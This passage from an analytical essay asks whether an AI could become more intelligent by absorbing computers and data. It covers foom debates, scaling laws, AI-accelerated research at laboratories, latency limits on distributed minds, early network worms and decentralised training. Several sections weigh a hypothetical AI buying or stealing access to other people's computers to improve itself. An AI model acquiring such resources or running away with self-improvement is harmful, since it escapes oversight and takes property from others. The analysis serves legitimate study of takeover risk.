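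Their argument depends on AI gaining power through adoption. A system that broke into computers, as Yudkowsky imagined, would not need institutions to adopt it. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it. Institutions may therefore slow AI's effects on the economy much more than they slow a race between laboratories. Progress in 2025 and 2026 fits this fairly well, since AI took over most of the coding at leading laboratories while many hospitals and government offices changed far less.

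### Several laboratories and many agents

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, and Chinese developers were some months behind with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This resembles Hanson's forecast more than Yudkowsky's. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes the typical explosion scenario, in which a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in the AI's design and races ahead. No such team has appeared. The leading models come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing and whose chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries.

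Large innovations do happen, however. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, and Google's competitors built their own models on it. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson what could change his mind short of the world ending, Hanson proposed on Overcoming Bias to judge the size of such advances by their citations. Bigger advances attract more citations, so an unusually uneven distribution of citations in machine learning would count against his view. But the transformer suggests that how easily an advance spreads matters more than its size, because even an enormous advance gives nobody a lasting lead if everyone can read about it.

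A short delay can also mean a large gap in ability. Suppose the leading system becomes 10 percent more capable each month, and a rival copies every improvement six months late. The leader stays about 1.8 times as capable as the rival. If automated research raises the monthly gain to 50 percent, the same delay makes the leader more than 11 times as capable. Laboratories that compete closely now could therefore become too unequal to compete, even if they stay six months apart, which would fit Yudkowsky's account of how a lead grows.

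Large teams of AI agents only partly fit either side's predictions. They divide up work as Hanson and Drexler expected, and each agent remains a separate program, as Evans and colleagues would point out. But many teams consist largely of copies of one model working for one company, so their cooperation is not trade between independent owners. It may strengthen the largest firms. If agents lower the cost of coordinating a thousand specialised tasks inside a company, Hanson's account of making and buying implies that the company will make more itself and buy less from others.

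The present balance also depends on laboratories continuing to leak or publish what they learn. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and they disclose less about their methods than Google did in 2017. They sell enough of their work to pay for the next model and use their best tools on their own research, which is much closer to UberTool's plan than anything Engelbart attempted.

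## Does more data and hardware make a system more intelligent?

The leading laboratories have spent years training models with more computers and more text. Their results are the best evidence on whether a system would become more intelligent by absorbing more of either, although none of these laboratories has studied a model that grew by absorbing other people's machines.

### A simple model of hardware growth

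The feedback equation that described the growth of ability can also describe hardware. Let *R* be the hardware a system holds, as a multiple of what it started with:

d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*p*

As before, *p* is the strength of the feedback. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double its original hardware if it kept to its starting pace. Three values of *p* give very different results from the same start, *R* = 1:

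| *p* | *R* at time *t* | *R* at *t* = 1 | *R* at *t* = 1.8 | Time to reach *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4/(2 − *t*)^2 | 4 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 2.7 | about 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)^2 | 2.25 | about 3.6 | 18 |

At *t* = 1 the three systems still have fairly similar amounts of hardware. By *t* = 1.8 the first has about 28 times as much as the third, and under the formula its hardware becomes infinite at *t* = 2.

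The number of computers is finite, however. Suppose the system starts with 1 percent of the world's computers, so that *R* can't exceed 100 until someone builds more. If a unit of time is a month, the first system has them all in less than two months, the second in four and a half months and the third in a year and a half. All three systems end up with the same number of computers, so *p* only determines how long everyone else has to respond. The model assumes that the system never loses a machine.

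In the earlier calculation, where each gain led to just one further gain, growth approached a limit if feedback was weak (*r* below 1). Here, every computer keeps helping for as long as the system holds it, so a low *p* slows growth without ending it.

Like *r*, *p* depends on both how much ability hardware adds and how much more hardware that ability brings in. Suppose doubling a system's hardware makes it 20 percent more able. Growth is then exponential only if that 20 percent gain doubles the rate at which the system obtains hardware. If the gain raises the rate by just 20 percent, *p* is about 0.26, and the system takes 39 months to go from 1 percent of the world's computers to all of them.

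### What extra computing power adds

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what returns an AI would get from investing in more computers, faster computers or better algorithms for itself, and treated this as an open problem in economics.

In the first, which he called a fizzle, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If *w* units of mental work yield a gain of log *w* (using natural logarithms), then 1,000 units yield 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises the yield to only 6.915, and another round adds almost nothing. Millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one such AI would.

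In the second case, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially, and no single system contributes much of the growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

The third case is an explosion. Yudkowsky's evidence for it came from human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, which suggests that better brains did not require exponentially more effort. He admitted that this comparison was "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns changes in the design of brains at least as much as their size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding hardware alone.

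Yudkowsky extended his earlier uranium comparison to the first nuclear reactor, which better explains why existing computers might matter. In December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile led on average to 1.0006 others, just enough to sustain the reaction. But about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

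An AI could also make some gains quickly and others slowly. Rewriting its code, or buying or stealing access to existing computers, might take hours, while building a chip factory takes years. Once the system had used up the spare hardware that already existed, its pace of improvement would depend on the slower gains, unless it could by then speed those up too.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter distinguished an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. Absorbing existing computers is outward growth for the system, but it doesn't add to the total amount of hardware until someone builds more machines. It only changes which system uses the hardware.

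Hutter then imagined a virtual world in which all minds and their surroundings run on the same accelerating hardware. Even if computing power grows enormously, the inhabitants may notice nothing, because their surroundings speed up as much as they do. Outsiders see everything happen faster, until they can no longer follow it. Whether anyone observes an explosion of intelligence depends on which parts of the world receive the extra computing power.

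Extra hardware can make today's AI more capable as well as faster. Developers can use it to train larger networks on more text, and the resulting models make better predictions. Models that reason through a problem before answering also tend to be more accurate when they have more computing time. It is still unclear how quickly these returns diminish.

### What doubling the data adds

Large language models are the closest real example of a machine that absorbs databases, because they learn from much of the public web. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is its average prediction error, so a lower loss is better.

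In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 represents uncertainty in the text itself, which no model could remove. The other two terms are errors due to the model's limited size and the limited amount of training text.

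Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For those values the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937. Doubling the text cuts the last term to 0.134 and the loss to 1.908, an improvement of 1.5 percent. This reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 6.9 equally likely choices to 6.7. The next doubling helps less, and unlimited text would only bring a model of this size down to 5.9.

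In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula from data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper. They found that the published numbers fitted the data poorly and proposed 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658. With these values, doubling Chinchilla's text lowers its loss by only about 0.9 percent.

A developer with more computing power would normally use it to train a larger model on more data. By the 2022 formula, ten times as much computing power, divided in the best proportions between model size and data, removes about 30 percent of the error that can be removed. The re-estimate puts the figure at about 34 percent. The returns are dependable but shrinking, since removing another 30 percent of what remains takes another tenfold increase.

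These formulas are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have changed both their models and their choice of text. But according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, switching from an earlier scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule corrected the one big mistake in how developers set up their training. The earlier rule made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, so adding hardware had improved them less than it could have.

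Loss is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a small improvement in average loss could come from the few that require real knowledge or reasoning. Models can also become much more capable without any improvement in loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

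Kaplan's figures show how much models with similar losses can differ in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists three versions of the model Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, with nearly identical losses. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's index of results from many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The independent evaluator METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in its models' measured abilities hasn't sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

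### How much text is left

If each addition of text makes a system only slightly better, the supply of text matters a great deal. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training runs kept growing as they had.

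Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is less than many people assumed. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the Chinchilla rule calls for roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model that followed this rule and used 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have about 900 billion parameters and would be trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the estimated stock of tokens.

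Anthropic's figures may be quite different. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations would cover about 41 trillion tokens. The word "most" also allows exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, the most capable models seem to have improved without any developer training on all existing text.

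Another way developers can get more out of the text they have is to use it to produce synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. Synthetic data helps most when something can check it, such as a program that runs the code or verifies the proof. Without a check, a model may relearn its own mistakes. Hutter's paper gives an extreme example of why quantity isn't enough: a library containing every possible book holds no information.

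Another way is to learn by trial and error, as models do in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. It studied no human games, played against itself for three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This method uses computing power instead of a database, but it works only if success can be measured. That is easy in Go, where the rules determine who won, but much harder for a business plan or a history essay.

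Learning by trial and error seems to have made a large difference to language models as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but the faster progress is hard to explain by the amount of text, since the public web did not suddenly double in size.

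### Training on a database and looking things up in it

A system can use a database without training on it. For example, if a library puts 5,000 reports on tides online, the system can search them when it needs to answer a question about tides.

A developer could train a model on the reports. Training makes tiny changes to billions of parameters so that the model predicts the text better. What the model learns can affect its answers on other subjects, so a pattern that runs through hundreds of reports might improve its answer to a question about harbour design. But training is expensive, and the model may not reliably reproduce a measurement that appeared only once. If the library corrects that measurement, the developer has no simple way to find the old one among the parameters and replace it.

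The model could instead search the reports when it answers a question. A search program finds a few relevant passages and adds them to the text the model is working on. The model uses them to write an answer that gives an exact figure and names the report. A correction takes effect as soon as the library makes it. But the model gets only what the search returns, so it will miss a pattern that runs through all 5,000 reports unless it reads a great many of them or writes a program to analyse them.

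Current assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get their general knowledge by absorbing a vast amount of text in training, before anyone uses them. That knowledge stops at a certain date, so for later facts they rely mainly on searching the web, databases or a customer's files.

This arrangement suits the problem Good identified in 1965, when he thought storing statements would be easier than recalling the right one. It also weakens the case for absorbing every database. An intelligent system gains most from training on material from which it can learn something general, and it probably learns very little from one more tide table after thousands of others. For such records, a good search program gives it nearly all the benefit of training with a tiny fraction of the resources.

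### How much AI speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that gains in AI ability now lead to further gains comes from inside the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledged that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

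One of Anthropic's regular tests resembles a small version of Good's design loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain comes from better code, with no extra data. Code that expert engineers had already tuned would presumably leave much less room for improvement.

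METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt to measure AI's effect on the company's progress as a whole. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

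*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. It is therefore easier to accept that there was a substantial speed-up than to accept an exact figure for how much of it AI caused.

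In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows how uneven these abilities are. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. Agents with such gaps can still speed up research because people do the parts that the agents can't, but those people then limit how fast it goes.

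### Better designs or more machines

These gains could come from better design, more hardware or both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method lets a developer train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, software has improved threefold. A system's overall progress is its software gains multiplied by the growth in its training hardware.

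Kaplan wrote that progress in algorithms has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to find how much AI must be helping. Suppose better software and bigger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while training hardware grows no faster than before, training runs still contribute one unit, so software must contribute three and improve three times as fast as it used to.

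Software progress depends on how fast researchers work and on the computers they need to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of progress is the square root of research labour multiplied by experimental computing power. If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimated a factor of four to nine, then raised it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

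Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that the computing power would probably not stay the same, because a company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more computers. Tadepalli used a similar model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tripling the rate of progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only three times as much if experimental computing power also triples. Tadepalli calculated that allowing for the extra computers brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

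If Tadepalli is right, a mild form of the hardware loop is already running. AI makes computers more useful for research, so the company buys more of them, and they help it build better AI. However, people still decide on the purchases.

Better designs may depend on more hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM. At 10<sup>17</sup> operations it was 28 times as efficient, and researchers extrapolated a figure of about 91 times for the scale at which Google introduced it. A laboratory with only small computers would have seen much less reason to switch.

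A method can work in a small experiment and fail in a large model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An AI that could run only small experiments might pursue many improvements that turned out to be useless to it.

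This matters for whether the design loop could run away by itself. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers an AI that improves its software while its hardware stays roughly fixed. Davidson divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio differs from the ratio of successive gains, but the threshold is again 1. Above it, progress explodes, and below it, progress fizzles out.

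Davidson used invented numbers to show how growing hardware can distort estimates of software progress. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so software seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match the result, so the improvement would be a factor of 2.5. Davidson considered the correction too small to be a serious obstacle to an explosion. It could still determine whether one happens if the ratio is close to 1. If research effort had tripled over the same year, the correction would lower the ratio from 1.10 to 0.83.

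Nobody outside the companies knows the real values, and Davidson asked the companies to publish them. Cotra pointed out that simply extrapolating the present acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes AI's contribution will grow faster than the problems get harder, and a single doubling of the pace isn't enough evidence for that.

Some research would continue even if hardware became scarce. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining and estimates how much computing power developers used to find each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power needed doubled every year. Barnett still concludes that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many useful ideas don't need a huge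 computer cluster.

Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and *When AI builds itself* lists shortages of chips and electricity among the things that could slow progress. An AI that wanted to improve itself would therefore have a good reason to seek more computers. But it could use many of them to test separate ideas and collect the results at the end. Those computers wouldn't need to communicate with one another during the tests, so the AI could improve its design with other people's hardware without making any of it part of its own mind.

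## Can scattered computers work as one mind?

Unlike a set of separate experiments, a single mind running on many computers would have to pass information between them constantly, because each part would need the others' latest results. How well it would work depends on how long signals take to arrive, how much data the connections can carry, and how much of the thinking has to happen one step at a time.

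### Delay, bandwidth and serial work

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to cover the 20,000 km to the opposite side of the Earth. A brain could tolerate that delay, since signals within the human brain take from a few milliseconds to 100, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so even the slowest signals arrive within about ten firings. But a processor running at 1 GHz goes through 100 million cycles in 100 milliseconds.

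The processor can do other work while it waits for an answer, unless its next step depends on that answer. In that case a faster processor only wastes more cycles. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) gives the example of a 10 GHz computer. Light travels just over an inch during each of its cycles, so a mind whose parts had to stay up to date with one another at that speed could hardly be bigger than that.

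Delay is the time before the first bit arrives, and bandwidth determines how long the rest take. Suppose computers in several cities are training a model with 100 billion parameters, and each has to send the others its changes to every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is 200 gigabytes, which takes nearly four and a half hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. In a data centre, the links between the chips in one server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. At 400 gigabytes a second, the same changes take half a second. In ordinary training, the machines exchange changes after every step. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, the computers in different cities would spend more than 99.9 percent of their time waiting.

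In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit that would remain even if every connection were perfect. If a share *s* of a task has to happen in order and *N* machines divide the rest, then

speed-up = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

When *s* is 1 percent, 100 machines finish the task about 50 times as fast as one machine, but a million machines finish it only about 100 times as fast.

Some steps run in order only because of how people wrote the program. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, gave the example of a program that sets A to 3 and then sets B to 4. The order doesn't matter, but the programmer had no way to indicate this in the programming language. A later line that adds A and B does have to wait for both. A superintelligence might find many steps that don't need to run in order, and so reduce *s*.

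A superintelligence that added computers could also take on bigger tasks. Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size, but the computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that as a task grows, the part that machines can share often grows with it, while the part that must be done in sequence stays about the same. A system with a million machines might therefore think about far more than a system with a hundred, without reaching any particular conclusion much sooner.

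### Why a bigger mind is slower or more divided

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what these limits would mean for computers the size of planets. He measured delay by a ratio, *S*:

*S* = length/(signal speed × time per cycle)

A brain is about 0.1 m long, its signals travel at about 100 m a second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, so *S*, the ratio of signal travel time to cycle time, is about 1. In a microprocessor of the time, *S* was between 0.001 and 0.01. Sandberg put the Internet at about 3, close to the brain's value, but with the length of 1,000 km that he used, this requires each computer to take about a millisecond per cycle, as a neuron does. For processors running at 1 GHz, *S* is about 3 million.

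A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculated that a software mind working at the same pace could extend about 30,000 km, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delays began to slow it down. That is more than twice the diameter of the Earth, so the speed of light doesn't rule out a mind that runs on computers on every continent and thinks at human speed.

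A faster mind would have to be smaller. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, it could span only 30 km, about the width of a city. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 30 m, the size of a large building. If this faster mind were spread around the world, it would wait 200 milliseconds for an answer from its farthest part, which would seem like more than two days. It would have to slow down to the pace of its most distant parts or leave them to think by themselves most of the time.

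Sandberg thought the brain already solves a small version of this problem. Its lower levels handle most perception and behaviour quickly, and slower, higher levels step in when necessary. People still feel like one mind, and consciously take credit for what their lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with more levels could be much larger and still feel unified, although its highest levels would be very slow. In his later post, he calculated that a planet-sized computer could keep all its parts synchronised only if it ran at about 25 cycles a second. A faster one would have to consist of smaller systems that were each synchronised internally and communicated with one another more slowly.

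It is debatable whether this would still be one mind. A large company also has departments that act quickly and a board that meets once a month, and Bostrom did not count companies as intellects. Sandberg's comparison with the brain shows that a mind can have slow upper levels, but the delays in a brain are only a few times longer than a neuron's cycle, not millions of times longer.

Connections also take up space. One of Sandberg's imaginary computers, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Each of its processing nodes is about 0.3 mm across and links to 100 others. Only 1 percent of the links are long, but they fill about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a layer 1,350 m thick around an interior full of cables. A bigger computer has longer links as well as more of them, so the volume of the links grows with the fourth power of the radius, while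 the volume of the nodes grows with the cube. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the amount of cable per node.

In a mind built like Zeus, each new computer is harder to connect than the one before, which counts against the claim that each gain makes the next one easier. A system spreading over the Internet could use existing cables, but it would have to share them with other users, and its own parts would compete for the same bandwidth.

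### Worms and volunteers

Programs have moved between computers since the early 1970s. On the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, a program called Creeper would begin to print a file, stop, transfer itself to another machine and start running there. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) described more ambitious programs at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which ran on many machines at once and found those machines on their own. They recommended both Brunner's novel, which was the source of the name "worm", and *The Adolescence of P-1* to their readers.

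The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them only tested their memory at night. A worm consisted of segments, each on a different machine. To grow, a segment queried one machine after another until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load the worm's program. The segment couldn't force a restart, because the Alto's design didn't let a program take over another machine through the network. Segments regularly sent one another reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. Shoch and Hupp left out the disk-writing software so that colleagues could trust a worm not to damage their files.

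One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another made wake-up calls by telephone. In an animation program, each segment drew complete frames and returned them to a central computer. The largest tests used up to 120 machines to find out which pairs of computers had trouble communicating. Shoch and Hupp did not measure the worms' overall efficiency, but they noted that the number of messages rises quickly as a worm grows. If each of *n* segments reports to all the others, every update takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three machines and 9,900 for a hundred. For bigger jobs they often used several small worms.

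One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of machines dead. Whenever anyone restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way to a new machine and had kept trying to spread. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, but they had prepared a message that ordered every worm on the network to stop. It worked, though by then about 100 machines had crashed. They never fully understood why worms sometimes grew out of control, but later ones ran without trouble for weeks.

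A broken cable could also make a worm grow. The worm was a set of copies, called segments, that kept count of one another. If someone disconnected the two halves of the network while a worm had one segment in each, each segment registered the other as lost and started a replacement. When the halves were connected again, there were two complete worms. A mind that had absorbed the second machine would instead have lost part of itself when the cable broke.

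Volunteer computing used far more machines and needed even less communication between them. SETI@home, which began in 1999, sent pieces of radio telescope recordings to volunteers' home computers, which searched them for signals from other civilisations. Folding@home simulates how proteins move. In April 2020, when many volunteers joined to help study the coronavirus, it reached about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by its own count, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

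A protein simulation, for example, is serial work because each step, covering a few millionths of a billionth of a second, depends on the one before. Folding@home therefore gives each computer its own short simulation and combines thousands of them statistically. The computers never communicate with each other, and because each task lasts for hours, they spend very little time sending or receiving data. In 2020, the project's central servers couldn't hand out tasks fast enough, and many new volunteers had to wait for work. The network could not have run one long simulation much faster than its best single computer.

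### Training one model in many places

Decentralised training means training one AI model on computers in separate places, connected by ordinary or long-distance links. It requires more coordination than protein simulation because every computer is changing the same model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to train a model that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Each volunteer's computer held a complete copy of the model.

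In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces how often the copies have to communicate. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) explains how it works. Each group of computers trains its own copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps, then compares the copy's parameters with the ones it started from. The method averages these differences across the groups, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version to every group. In the original experiments, eight groups communicated 500 times less often than usual and produced a model about as good as one trained in the ordinary way. The models in those experiments had at most 400 million parameters.

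This changes the earlier example a great deal. Suppose again that a step takes ten seconds and that sending a full set of changes takes 16,000 seconds:

| Steps between exchanges | Size of the changes sent | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full size | 0.06% |
| 500 | full size | 24% |
| 500 | compressed 100-fold | 97% |

The drawback is that the copies become less alike between exchanges. If they train separately for too long, the average of their changes may not work well for any of them.

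The company Prime Intellect used the method on a larger scale in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Up to 14 approved participants contributed 112 data-centre chips between them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then needed 8.3 minutes to synchronise, so they spent 82 percent of the time computing. The resulting model was weak, scoring 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25 percent. Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B, trained in a data centre on twice as much text, scored 41.7 percent. Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters from 2025, did no better than guessing.

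INTELLECT-2, also from 2025, divided the work differently. Scattered computers ran copies of a 32-billion-parameter model that attempted mathematics and programming problems, and a central group of machines used those attempts to train the model by reinforcement learning. This suits slow connections because the copies send back only text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, which has more than 100 billion parameters, on a single cluster of 512 chips.

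Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the Internet, and in March 2026 they described the run as the largest decentralised pretraining run so far. About 17 participants at a time trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and at least 70 took part in all. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, but few people have those at home. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised for 70 seconds, so the machines spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

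Heavy compression made this possible. A participant's computer sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so the computer sent 896 bits instead of 131,072. It added the unsent changes to the next round's, so a small change that kept recurring eventually became large enough to send.

The open run also needed protection from cheating, because participants earned rewards for their contributions. A validator program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model on the text assigned to that participant. If the changes helped more on other text, the program treated the work as copied and gave a negative score. Fewer people took part than the organisers had planned for, so the organisers extended the training schedule. Late in the run, progress stalled until they made the shared updates smaller.

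Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly more than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. That was a big improvement on earlier decentralised models, but still about three years behind centralised training. The run took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, would be about 200 times as large.

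Every participant in these runs held a complete copy of the model, so anyone who lost the connection still had a working version. In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues got much closer to absorption by dividing the model itself in a system called Agora. They cut an 8.6-billion-parameter network into seven stages and gave each computer only one, which was useless by itself. A program sent each piece of text through one computer at each stage, and each computer passed its results to the next in a form about 100 times smaller than usual.

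The 330 contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards, and the run lasted 40 days. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued because several computers held each stage. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63 percent as much text as a data centre. In trials with a smaller model, training began to deteriorate when fewer than about 85 percent of the computers took part in synchronising. Agora still depended on a central program, run by the company Pluralis, to admit new computers and assign them to stages.

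Even data centres lose a lot of time if every machine has to stay synchronised. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulates much larger systems in which each chip fails about once a year, so with 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. At that size, a single tightly connected system does useful work only 40 percent of the time, even if it can continue without the failed section. Sixteen groups that train independently and combine their changes in the background do useful work 86 percent of the time.

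Google DeepMind (2026) also tested the method outside simulations. Using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have allowed. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Google hopes to use idle computers across its data centres (Miller, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, 2026), just as Shoch and Hupp hoped to use idle Altos.

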